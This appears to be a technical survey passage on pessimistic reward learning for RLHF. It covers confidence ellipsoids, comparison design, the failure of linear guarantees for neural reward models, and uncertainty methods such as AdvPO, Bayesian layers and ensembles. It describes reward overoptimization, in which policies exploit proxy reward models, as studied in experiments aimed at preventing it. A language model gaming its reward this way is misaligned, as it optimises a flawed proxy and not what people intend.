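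If the checks show that the data are too sparse and new labels are possible, the developer has to choose which pairs to compare. Zhu and colleagues suggest the pair with the largest ‖φ(s,a_1) − φ(s,a_2)‖_(M⁻¹), which is the pair whose feature difference past comparisons cover worst. This reduces uncertainty in general but ignores which policies the developer is considering.

The earlier dataset, with 90 comparisons of accuracy and 10 of verbosity, shows the difference. The candidate policy is 0.4 units more accurate and 0.4 units less verbose than the baseline. The last column shows how much one new comparison would reduce the square of that policy's coverage coefficient when λ = 0.

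| Feature difference of the new pair | Uncertainty of the pair, ‖x‖_(M⁻¹)/√n | Reduction for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| (0, 1) | 0.32 | 8.2% |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 6.4% |
| (1, −1) | 0.33 | 10.0% |

The uncertainty rule ranks the last two pairs equally, but the pair (1, −1) is better because it gives labellers the same trade-off as the choice between the candidate and the baseline.

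The expected answer also matters, so the developer should multiply each pair's squared length by the slope of the sigmoid at that pair's expected gap. A pair with squared length 1 and an expected gap of 0 scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, while a pair with squared length 4 and an expected gap of 5 scores 0.0066 × 4 ≈ 0.03.

Optimal design plans a whole batch of comparisons. A D-optimal design chooses each pair's share of the batch to maximise the determinant of Σ_D, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same shares also minimise the largest uncertainty of any available pair, which is then √d in the Σ_D⁻¹ norm.

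In the four-action problem, the actions form a square in the two features that matter. The D-optimal design compares only opposite corners, with half the labels comparing action 1 with action 3 and the other half comparing action 2 with action 4. Σ_D is then the identity matrix, and the largest uncertainty is √2, compared with 100 in the original dataset of 10,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons from this design, the textbook radius, and estimates close to the truth, the pessimistic rule picks the best action whichever of the four actions supplies v.

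Recent methods use uncertainty to choose comparisons, but only among promising policies. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) introduces BRIDGE, an algorithm that first uses expert demonstrations to rule out policies that behave very differently from the expert. In each round, it selects the two still-plausible policies with the most uncertain difference in average features, adding a bonus where the effects of actions are also uncertain. A person then compares one trajectory from each. The bound on BRIDGE's total loss over T rounds grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and for fixed T goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated control tasks, it lost less reward than either imitation or online preference learning alone. The method relies on demonstrations from an optimal expert,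 which few language model developers could count on.

Weng and colleagues analyse online alignment, in which the current policy supplies one response in each new pair. Their bound depends on a property of the policy class instead of how well a fixed dataset covers the best policy, so new data can make up for a poor initial dataset. The corruption term α remains, because new labels from an unreliable source have the same faults as the old ones.

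Lemma 3.1 still applies when pairs are chosen by Zhu and colleagues' uncertainty rule or a D-optimal design, but not when they are chosen by their expected gap or by which policies still look promising.

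## Why the construction breaks for neural rewards

The guarantees so far assume a reward θ·φ(s,a) with fixed features. Developers usually train the whole network, so the reward r_θ(s,a) depends nonlinearly on the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case. They extend the bound on the fit's error to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound is much weaker.

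### The loss is no longer convex

Let g_i(θ) be the reward gap that the weights θ predict for record i, which for a linear reward is θ·x_i. The logistic loss keeps its form, and its second derivative becomes

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ w(g_i) ∇g_i ∇g_iᵀ − (1/n) Σ (y_i − sigmoid(g_i)) ∇²g_i.

The first sum is the same as in the linear case, with the gradient ∇g_i in place of the feature difference x_i, and it never makes the loss curve downwards. The second sum multiplies the prediction error on each record by the network's curvature ∇²g_i, which is zero for a linear reward. This product can have either sign, so the loss can curve downwards in some directions.

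A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Suppose a response has a single input x and the reward is

r_θ(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁x) + u₂·max(0, w₂x).

Let the true weights (w₁, w₂, u₁, u₂) be (1, −1, 2, 1). The reward is then 2x for positive x and |x| for negative x. Swapping the two units gives the weights (−1, 1, 1, 2), which produce the same reward for every x. At the midpoint of these two settings, the weights are (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), so the reward is zero for every x.

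Suppose people compare a response with x = 1 to one with x = 0. The true reward gap is 2, so the first response wins 88% of the time. With plenty of data, the average loss is 0.37 at both equivalent parameter settings and 0.69 at the midpoint between them. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

With a neural reward and unlimited data, θ* is still a global minimum of the loss. Zhu and colleagues show that this loss equals the unavoidable randomness of the labels plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win rates, and the divergence is zero at θ*. But θ* may not be the only global minimum, and a training algorithm may not reach any of them.

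If training stops at a loss ε above the global minimum, the proof still works, but the radius also needs an extra term of order √(ε/γ). When reward differences can reach 5, 1/γ is 150, so even ε = 0.01 adds about 1.2 to the radius. A solver can certify that ε is negligible for a linear reward, but there is usually no practical way to determine ε for a large network.

### An error that more data does not remove

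Theorem A.2 of Zhu and colleagues assumes three bounds that hold for all allowed weights and all responses. The reward is at most α₀ in size, its gradient with respect to the weights has length at most α₁, and its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most α₂. Then, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C·√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)·B² ).

Here γ = 1/(2 + e^(2α₀) + e^(−2α₀)), and Σ_D averages ∇g_i ∇g_iᵀ at the true weights θ*. For a linear reward α₂ is zero and the theorem reduces to Lemma 3.1. (The proof prints LB in place of α₀ in γ, a leftover from the linear case.)

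The two terms containing α₂ do not depend on n, so collecting more comparisons does not shrink them. They come from the proof's lower bound on the curvature of the loss. Each prediction error is at most 1 and each ∇²g_i has norm at most 2α₂, so the new sum can reduce the curvature by up to 2α₂ in any direction, which accounts for α₂/γ. The gradients ∇g_i also change as the weights move away from θ*, which accounts for α₁α₂B. Because θ̂ and θ* are at most 2B apart, the proof can bound the total error that this lost curvature adds.

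Suppose α₁ = 1, B = 2 and reward differences can reach 5. A curvature bound of α₂ = 0.1 is mild, since the gradient can then change by at most 0.4 across the set of allowed weights. With C = 1 and λ close to zero, the theorem's error bound can't fall below 2√(0.1 × 152) = 7.8. Even without any labels, the error in this metric is at most 4α₁B = 8. The theorem therefore provides almost no information about this network at any sample size.

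Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain an error that vanishes as n grows when α₂ > 0. The worst-case treatment of the prediction errors is clearly too pessimistic, because at θ* each y_i − sigmoid(g_i) is mean-zero noise, so the average of these errors times the curvature shrinks like 1/√n.

However, better averaging can't remove the constant term under these assumptions alone, as the two-unit network shows. The estimate may be the exchanged weights, which fit any dataset as well as the true ones. The gradient of the recorded gap at the true weights is (2, 0, 1, 0), and the two weight vectors differ by (−2, 2, −1, 1), so the length of their difference under Σ_D is |−4 − 1| = 5 for every n. (The kink in max(0, z) puts this network outside Theorem A.2, but exchanging units also leaves the reward unchanged for smooth activation functions.) Any proof that the error vanishes must therefore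 exclude the exchanged weights. A limit on the length or the sum of the weights can't do so, because exchanging units changes neither.

### Distance between weights and distance between rewards

In the linear case, the length of a parameter change under Σ_D equaled the amount by which it altered the recorded gaps, so the ellipsoid constrained rewards as well as parameters. In the two-unit network, exchanging the units has length 5 but alters no gap.

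Conversely, the ellipsoid can allow a change that would be easy to detect from the labels. Changing w₂ from −1 to 1 has length zero under Σ_D, because the second unit is inactive at x = 1 and small changes to w₂ have no effect there. But the full change activates the unit and raises the recorded gap from 2 to 3, so the predicted win rate rises from 88% to 95%.

Larger networks have far more equivalent settings. A layer's 100 hidden units can be reordered in 100! ways, about 10^158, without changing the function if each unit's weights move with it. Networks with max(0, z) units also have a continuum of equivalent settings, because multiplying a unit's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

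The number of weights is a separate problem. Suppose a reward model has 6 billion weights and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. Even if every gap is close to zero, so that 1/γ is at its minimum of 4, the statistical term alone gives a radius of 4 × √60,000 = 980 with C = 1. Σ_D has at most 100,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so more than 99.99% of the directions in weight space have no data, and a penalty computed from this matrix would depend mostly on λ.

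The developer couldn't construct the ellipsoid in any case, because Σ_D in Theorem A.2 uses gradients evaluated at θ*, which is unknown. For a linear reward, the gradient of the gap is x_i for any weights, so Σ_D can be computed without knowing θ*.

### The lowest reward has no formula

Suppose we had a valid set of weights anyway. The lower bound for a policy π would be the minimum over that set of

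average over s of [r_θ(s, π(s)) − r_θ(s, π_ref(s))],

where the baseline π_ref replaces the reference vector v. The closed form no longer applies, because a network's average reward does not depend only on the average features x_π. Each evaluation requires running the network on many prompts. The minimisation over weights is also non-convex.

The developer can restore the formula by replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ̂, which uses the gradient of r_θ̂(s,a) as the feature vector. By Taylor's theorem, the approximation is off by at most 2α₂B² for each response, which is 0.8 with the numbers above. The lower bound subtracts one response's reward from another's, so the two errors can total 1.6, and the developer must add that amount to the penalty to keep the bound valid. The approximation is worse for the exchanged units than in this mild case, because it predicts that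 the gap falls by 5 when the gap does not change.

Solving the original problem numerically can produce a lower bound that is too high. If the optimiser fails to reach the global minimum, it returns a reward above the true minimum, and the rule may then choose a policy that a correct bound would reject. Any error in the closed form for linear rewards could only make the bound too low.

### A bound that does vanish, under strong conditions

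Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address the question that Theorem A.2 leaves open. Their Theorem 1 gives an error that goes to zero for nonlinear rewards. For large n and λ = 0 it is close to

(1/γ)·√( (d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n ),

which is of the same order as the linear lemma.

The improvement comes from the averaging argument. At θ*, the prediction errors have mean zero, so by Hoeffding's inequality each entry of the new sum shrinks like 1/√n. If the reward's third derivatives are also bounded, moving away from θ* changes these entries in proportion to the distance. In an example with two weights, Guoxi Chen and colleagues averaged 100 simulations and found that the new sum fell at roughly the 1/√n rate.

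Writing u for the error under Σ_D + λI, the argument ends in an inequality of the form

a₁u ≤ a₀ + a₂u²,

where a₀ shrinks with n and a₂ measures the nonlinearity. A small u satisfies it, but so does a large enough one. The theorem excludes the large solutions by requiring B, the limit on the length of the weights, to be below a threshold. In effect it assumes that θ̂ is already close to θ*.

This condition is much more restrictive than it looks. Let b₁ bound the length of the reward's gradient and c₁ bound each entry of its second-derivative matrix. The eigenvalues of Σ_D add up to at most 4b₁², so the smallest, α, is at most 4b₁²/d. Substituting this into the threshold shows that, for every n and λ, the theorem requires

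B < b₁/(2c₁d²).

With d = 100 weights and b₁ = c₁ = 1, B must be below 0.00005. Changing the weights within the allowed range then changes a response's reward by at most 0.0001. The error vanishes, but the allowed reward functions were almost identical to begin with. The condition is reasonable only when c₁ is tiny, meaning the reward is almost linear in its weights.

The theorem also requires α to be positive, so the data must cover every direction in weight space. This fails whenever there are fewer comparisons than weights. It also fails for any network with active max(0, z) units, regardless of the data, because rescaling a unit does not change any reward gap. An output bias causes the same failure, since it raises all rewards equally. Guoxi Chen and colleagues omit that bias in their experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They trained a reward network with 84 weights on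 100 comparisons, then added 50 trajectories. Choosing these to raise the smallest eigenvalue increased accuracy from 73% to 96%, while choosing them at random increased it only to 77%. This is encouraging for small networks, but it is a single task with more comparisons than weights, whereas language models have fewer.

A second theorem in the paper keeps the same kind of condition on B but replaces θ* with θ̂ in Σ_D, so a developer can compute the matrix. The resulting policy guarantee is for the greedy policy, and it depends on coverage of every direction instead of only those that matter to a good policy.

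Guoxi Chen and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, with an example in which pessimism also fails when α = 0. Four trajectories have linear rewards, and the best one depends on a weight that no comparison tests. Pessimistic MLE never chooses the best trajectory and loses about 1. Theorem 3.2 already allows for this failure because the data don't cover the best policy. The pessimistic rule can still compete with the trajectories that the data do cover, so its guarantee is still meaningful when α = 0.

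### Freezing the network

A simpler way to recover the linear theory is to train the network, freeze all but its last layer, and use that layer's inputs as φ(s,a). The loss is then convex in the remaining weights, Σ_D is computable, and the closed form applies again.

The radius is still far too large to use. Take d = 4,096 features, n = 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences of up to 5. Then 1/γ = 2 + e⁵ + e^(−5) = 150, and with C = 1 and λ negligible

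f = 150 × √(4,099/100,000) = 30.

The penalty is below 5, the full range of reward differences, only if a policy's coverage coefficient is below 0.16. The average of x_iᵀΣ_D⁻¹x_i over the data always equals d = 4,096 when Σ_D is invertible, so a typical recorded feature difference has length √4,096 = 64 in the Σ_D⁻¹ norm, far above 0.16.

| Radius | f | Penalty on a typical recorded pair |
|---|---|---|
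| Lemma 3.1, reward differences up to 5 | 30 | 1,900 |
| Lemma 3.1, all differences near zero | 0.81 | 52 |
| textbook large-sample ellipsoid | 0.41 | 26 |

An ordinary 95% interval for one such pair, chosen in advance, would be about ±0.8. Most of the penalty in the last row therefore comes from covering all 4,096 directions at once. Averaging features over prompts can shorten x_π considerably, but this does not help the per-response rule.

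The effective number of directions may be smaller than d. The proof of Lemma 3.1 uses d only as an upper limit on the trace of Σ_D(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹, which roughly counts the eigenvalues of Σ_D larger than λ. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold. If the effective number is 100, the textbook penalty on a typical pair falls to about 0.7, which is usable. But a curved low-dimensional manifold can still span all 4,096 directions, so a developer would need to check the eigenvalues.

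Even a usable radius wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the features were learned from the labels, while Lemma 3.1 treats the x_i as fixed and the labels as independent noise. Suppose 10,000 labels are coin flips and the network has memorised them, producing a feature that is always one unit higher for the response marked as better. The feature's true weight is zero, but the last layer fits a large positive weight, limited only by B. Σ_D includes 10,000 one-unit differences along this feature, so the 95% penalty for one unit of it is only 0.04.

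Splitting the data fixes this particular problem. The developer trains the features on one half of the comparisons, then fits the last layer and computes Σ_D on the other half. The features don't depend on the second half, so the lemma applies to it, but the radius is √2 times larger because the last layer is fitted to half as many labels.

Even with splitting, the true reward may not be linear in the learned features. If it isn't, no θ* exists, and the ellipsoid shrinks around the best linear fit. The same thing happened when accuracy was missing from φ and the ellipsoid shrank around the wrong verbosity weight. Training gives some reason to hope that the features capture what labellers care about, but only for responses like those in the data.

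Pessimism matters most for unfamiliar responses, but a frozen network may not distinguish them from familiar ones. Suppose one feature is tanh(x), where x is a response's length in some unit. The feature is 0.995 at x = 3 and 1.000 at x = 30. If the data contain lengths only up to 3, a response ten times longer than any of them gets almost the same features as a familiar one, and so almost the same reward and penalty. Σ_D is computed from the same features φ, so it can't recover the difference in length.

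### A set of reward functions

A statistically sound replacement drops the weights and keeps a set of reward functions. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a class G of candidate rewards, such as all the functions that a given network can compute. They fit r̂, the member of G that makes the labels most probable, and keep each r in G for which

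log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of r̂ − c·log(N/δ).

If G is finite, N is the number of functions in it. Otherwise N is the bracketing number, the number of pairs of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every candidate's predicted probabilities within a width of 1/n. If G contains the true reward r*, the confidence set contains it with high probability. This extends the idea behind Lee and colleagues' confidence set for logistic models to any class of functions.

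The proof doesn't require derivatives, convexity or a unique parameter. For any one candidate r, the ratio of the probability r gives the observed label to that label's true probability has expected value 1, because averaging over the true labels gives the sum of r's probabilities, which is 1. The product of these ratios over n independent records also has expected value 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Summing over N candidates, the probability that any of them, including r̂, has a log-likelihood more than log(N/δ) above that of r* is at most δ. For infinite classes, the brackets keep the expected product at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is below e.

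Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, so the tolerance is log 20,000 ≈ 9.9. If one response has beaten another in 73 of 100 comparisons and the candidates include one close to the best fit, the set keeps the candidates that assign the first response a reward about 0.05 to 2.1 higher than the second's. With a million candidates, the tolerance rises only to 16.8.

Exchanging hidden units no longer causes trouble, since both settings of the weights compute the same function and count as one candidate.

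The policy step is the pessimistic one. Zhan and colleagues choose the policy whose average reward exceeds that of a reference distribution by the most, under the least favourable r in the set. With high probability, the chosen policy's loss compared with any target policy π is at most

κ·C(π)·√( c·log(N/δ)/n ),

where κ is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope, as 1/γ was before. C(π) replaces the coverage coefficient. For each candidate r, one divides the error in π's advantage over the reference by the root-mean-square error in the gaps between compared responses, and C(π) is the largest such ratio. As in the linear case, the data need to cover only the target.

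To derive the bound, Zhan and colleagues first show that every r in the set predicts nearly the right win rates on average over the data distribution. They then divide by the smallest slope to bound reward gaps, and use C(π) to extend this bound from the compared responses to the target policy's responses. For linear rewards, log N is of order d up to a logarithmic factor, so the result recovers the earlier rate.

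For large networks, log N and C(π) may both be too large for the bound to be useful. If log N is estimated by counting weights, it is at least of order d, the number of weights. With 6 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, log N far exceeds 69,000, the total log loss of a model that predicts 50% for every pair. The confidence set then contains the reward that is zero everywhere, so no policy's lower bound can be positive and the rule never prefers another policy to the baseline.

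Restricting the network to its last layer does not obviously help. With constants of 1, the tolerance is about 4,096 × log 100,000 = 47,000. If every true gap were 1, a perfect model's log-likelihood would exceed the coin flip's by only 11,000. Complexity measures based on the size of the weights instead of their number could give a smaller tolerance.

C(π) grows as the reward class becomes more flexible. If some candidate reward matches the true reward on every compared pair but gives a different advantage for the target policy, the denominator is zero and C(π) is infinite. Linear rewards rule out many such candidates because they share weights across responses, while a flexible network rules out fewer.

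Guoxi Chen and colleagues also object that C(π) can't be computed, because it involves the true reward and a maximum over the whole class. This matters for planning data collection, though the coverage coefficient of the best policy was unknown in the linear case too.

### The remaining obstacle is the inner minimisation

Even when the set is small, the algorithm has to find the least favourable reward in it for each policy. For a neural network, this means searching over all the weights again for every policy, while keeping the labels nearly as probable as they are under r̂. The theorem assumes that this search finds the exact minimum, which a local search can't guarantee.

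Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor fit. Training then alternates between gradient steps on the reward network, which lower the policy's reward relative to the reference while still fitting the labels, and gradient steps on the policy, which raise its reward. Each reward step needs only one sample from the policy, one from the reference and one recorded comparison, so the method is practical to run. But alternating gradient steps on two neural networks need not converge to the solution the theorem describes, and the penalty weight has to be tuned because it no longer corresponds to a known δ.

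Later theoretical work still uses likelihood-based confidence sets. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same lemma to build confidence sets for both the preferences and the effects of actions. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds a set around the maximum-likelihood estimate of a trajectory's total reward, then collects a new comparison between the two plausible policies whose values are most uncertain. Its bound still contains κ and a coverage coefficient.

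Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid constructing a set at all, on the grounds that confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for arbitrary neural networks. They fit a single reward by minimising

ℓ(r) + μ·J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy can achieve under r, and μ > 0 is a chosen constant. The second term favours rewards that fit the labels without promising much. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so lowering every reward would reduce J* for free. Cen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the average reward under a calibration policy at zero, which plays the part of the reference vector v.

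There is now one minimisation over rewards instead of one for each policy, and it can be run on a language model. But the theoretical guarantee still assumes the reward is linear in fixed features.

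## Approximate lower bounds for neural reward models

With a neural reward model, developers cannot compute the exact lower bound, because they have neither a valid ellipsoid nor a reliable way to find the lowest reward inside it. Most of them compute something of this form instead:

estimated reward − c × uncertainty.

The developer approximates the uncertainty and chooses the weight c by experiment. The approximations differ mainly in how much of the network they treat as uncertain.

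### AdvPO: pessimism over the last layer

The closest relative of pessimistic MLE is adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested on language models with 7 billion weights. It takes a trained reward model, uses the inputs to the last layer as the features φ(s,a), and treats only the last layer's weights θ as uncertain. The uncertainty of a response is

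U(s,a) = b·√(φ(s,a)ᵀ M_D⁻¹ φ(s,a)), where M_D = λI + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum runs over every response in the comparison data, winners and losers alike, and b takes the place of the radius f.

Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from each response's reward. AdvPO instead finds the worst weights for the policy as a whole, among all θ within distance b of θ̂ in the M_D metric. It maximises the policy's average reward under those weights, minus the average reward of reference responses and the usual KL penalty. The reference responses can be human-written answers or outputs of the starting model, and their average feature vector is the reference vector v. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus v, the formula from the linear case gives the worst weights θ_low, with b, M_D and g in place of f, M and x_π. PPO can then use θ_low·φ(s,a) as the reward for each sampled response. In the earlier dataset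 of 100 comparisons, θ̂ was (1.25, −1.25) and θ_low was (1.15, −0.35), so PPO would reward a gain in accuracy at 92% of its estimated value and a cut in verbosity at 28%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than subtracting U from each reward, using the same Jensen's inequality argument as in the linear case. The batch size limits the advantage if g comes from one batch of sampled responses. The experiments used batches of 64, and the average of 64 independent feature differences is still about an eighth as long as a typical single difference, even if the uncertainty cancels perfectly over all prompts.

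The method needs only one reward model, one stored inverse and about d² multiplications per response. But the guarantee no longer holds, partly because the network learned its features from the same labels. The supporting theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant to the error bound. Zhang and colleagues drop this constant because it is the same for every response, but the error it covers can differ between responses.

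M_D is also a problem because it is built from the feature vectors of single responses rather than from the differences between paired responses, as Σ_D is. Suppose that the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs are equally verbose, but both are one unit above average for half the prompts and one unit below for the rest. The labels then contain no information about verbosity. But verbosity's entry in M_D is about 2,000, so the uncertainty for one unit of verbosity is b/√2000 = 0.022b. A matrix of differences with λ = 1 would give b, about 45 times as much. The proof uses a step from models in which each observation depends on one feature vector, and for comparisons that step is valid only with differences.

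### What the AdvPO experiments found

The first experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels for a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Zhang and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dialogues and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 30% of the labels and set the KL penalty to zero to make overoptimization as severe as possible. Over 1,500 steps of ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, and the policy stayed close to its starting point even without a KL penalty.

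U also grew as the proxy and gold rewards moved apart. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was a poorer warning signal, particularly on TL;DR, and using five models did not help. A Gaussian process, another standard way of estimating uncertainty, gave a false warning on TL;DR, where its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

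A second set of experiments used real human labels and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, out of 200 for HH and 100 for TL;DR.

| Opponent | HH, won–lost | TL;DR, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
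| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| U subtracted from each response | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| three 3-billion-weight models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the references seem to account for much of the gain on TL;DR. Its lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the references, and with 100 prompts that 55 to 39 split would arise by chance about one time in eight. AdvPO without references loses to the full version by about as much as PPO does. This fits the linear theory, in which the choice of v can decide whether pessimism works.

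The comparison with U subtracted from each response is harder to interpret. That version apparently had no references, so its losses could come from the per-response penalty or from the lack of references. Zhang and colleagues also chose checkpoints differently for the two methods, taking the one with the highest validation reward for PPO but also requiring for AdvPO that uncertainty had stopped rising.

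These experiments are dated, since their models are from 2023. Later work keeps the idea but implements it differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty with a reference vector, but computes the covariance matrix from the responses of the supervised fine-tuned model, the usual starting point for RLHF. That matrix requires no labels, so it doesn't change as people make more comparisons. The penalty measures uncertainty about the reward only if the comparisons cover the same directions as the model's own responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) moves pessimism into the training of the reward model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n sampling.

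### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer starts from a normal prior on θ and approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹. This is the Laplace approximation, and its matrix is

H = λI + Σ w(θ̂·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The matrix H is the Fisher information matrix from the linear case plus the prior's λI. It uses feature differences, so it avoids AdvPO's error, and it takes about the same amount of computation. The standard deviation of a response's reward relative to v is √((φ − v)ᵀH⁻¹(φ − v)).

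The confidence level now depends on the prior, and the calculation still treats the learned features as known. An ordinary 95% interval also covers only one response at a time.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with three others: an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model, an ensemble of separately fine-tuned adapters, and dropout, which measures how much the reward changes when random parts of the last hidden layer are switched off. The reward models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights and were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, then evaluated on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

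The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general-purpose model. Gains from larger models tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

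Two simplifications may have affected the scores. First, the tested version of H omits the slopes w to save computation, so a comparison with an expected reward gap of 4 counts as much as an even one, although it carries about a fourteenth of the information. Second, the evaluation gives each response its own interval, without a reference vector, and treats a prediction as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. As in the earlier two-response example, a feature that both responses share and no comparison tests can make both intervals very wide. The pair would then probably count as uncertain even if the data determine its reward gap well.

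The predicted bounds passed the calibration test, with average errors below 0.01. The test penalises bounds that are too narrow, so very wide bounds would also pass. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so its results don't establish whether any of the four methods gives good warnings about responses a policy finds by searching for high rewards.

### Linearizing the whole network

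The same approximation can cover weights deeper in the network. Let J(s,a) be the gradient of the reward with respect to the uncertain weights, evaluated at their trained values. For small changes in these weights, the reward changes roughly linearly, so its variance is about J Σ Jᵀ, where Σ is the approximate covariance of the weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies this to the adapters of a reward model fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to otherwise frozen layers. It then subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits this approach with reducing overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

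This takes much more memory and computation than the last layer alone. With 10 million adapter weights, a full covariance matrix would have 10^14 entries. The method, known as Laplace-LoRA, therefore breaks the curvature matrix into smaller factors, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even these factors use so much memory that the method has to compress them further, and that it has to run backpropagation through the model at test time. The factorization and compression add errors to those of the linear approximation.

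Using deeper weights doesn't guarantee that the method will assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar responses. In the earlier example, the feature tanh(x) was almost the same for responses of length 3 and 30. If the feature is instead tanh(ux), with a trained weight u equal to 1, the gradient with respect to u is 0.03 at length 3 and practically zero at length 30, where the curve is flat. The linearized model therefore adds almost no uncertainty from u for the longer response.

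Theoretical guarantees for linearized networks exist, but under extreme conditions. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses two options and sees which one a person prefers. They prove that the estimated reward gap between any two options is off by at most νσ + 2ε, where σ has the familiar form of a length under an inverse matrix of gradient differences. The theorem takes these gradients at the network's random initial weights. The extra error is

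ε = C·m^(−1/6)·√(log m)·L³·(t/λ)^(4/3),

where m is the width of the hidden layers, L the depth and t the number of comparisons. With C = λ = 1, L = 2 and t = 10,000, ε falls below 1 only when the layers are more than 10^43 units wide. Even then it would be as large as the largest reward the theorem allows.

The experiments used two hidden layers of width 50 and gradients at the trained weights, which the theorem does not cover. They also set the multiplier ν to 1, although the theorem requires at least 7.9 when δ = 0.05 and λ = 1. The neural learners did better than linear ones on two synthetic reward functions, with five options per round. But they added the uncertainty as an exploration bonus, so the results don't show that subtracting it would protect an offline policy. A later bound in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) still uses the initial weights and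 needs very wide layers.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much K reward models disagree, so it needs no matrix. Developers train the models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. Worst-case optimization scores each response by the lowest of the K rewards, while uncertainty-weighted optimization uses their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

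Taking the ensemble minimum is much less pessimistic than using the textbook confidence ellipsoid. If the members' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The ellipsoid for 4,096 features subtracts about 65 standard deviations, because its bound must hold for every response at once.

Comparisons do not determine each ensemble member's overall reward level. If one member rates every response 3 lower than the others do, its reward will nearly always be the lowest, and taking the minimum will be no better than using that model alone. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero. Subtracting each member's average reward on a set of reference responses would have the same effect.

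*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) provided early evidence for the method in experiments with a gold reward model. Conservative scoring eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, it usually beat a single reward model but eliminated overoptimization only when combined with a suitable KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that taking the minimum score across the ensemble can also be too conservative and reduce performance.

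A full ensemble needs K reward models in memory during policy training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less memory by putting several linear heads on one shared network and taking the minimum of their outputs. But because the heads share the network's features, if two responses have the same features, each head gives both responses the same reward.

Suppose each ensemble member's error has a part shared by all members, with standard deviation 1, and an individual part with standard deviation 0.3. Disagreement between members measures only the individual part. The error of their mean still has a standard deviation of about 1.01 with five members and 1.00 with a hundred. The omitted-feature example is an extreme case of shared error. With 10,000 comparisons, models fitted to resampled data would give padding a reward close to 0.30, with a spread of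 about 0.02. The lowest of five would be about 0.28, while the true change in reward is −0.50.

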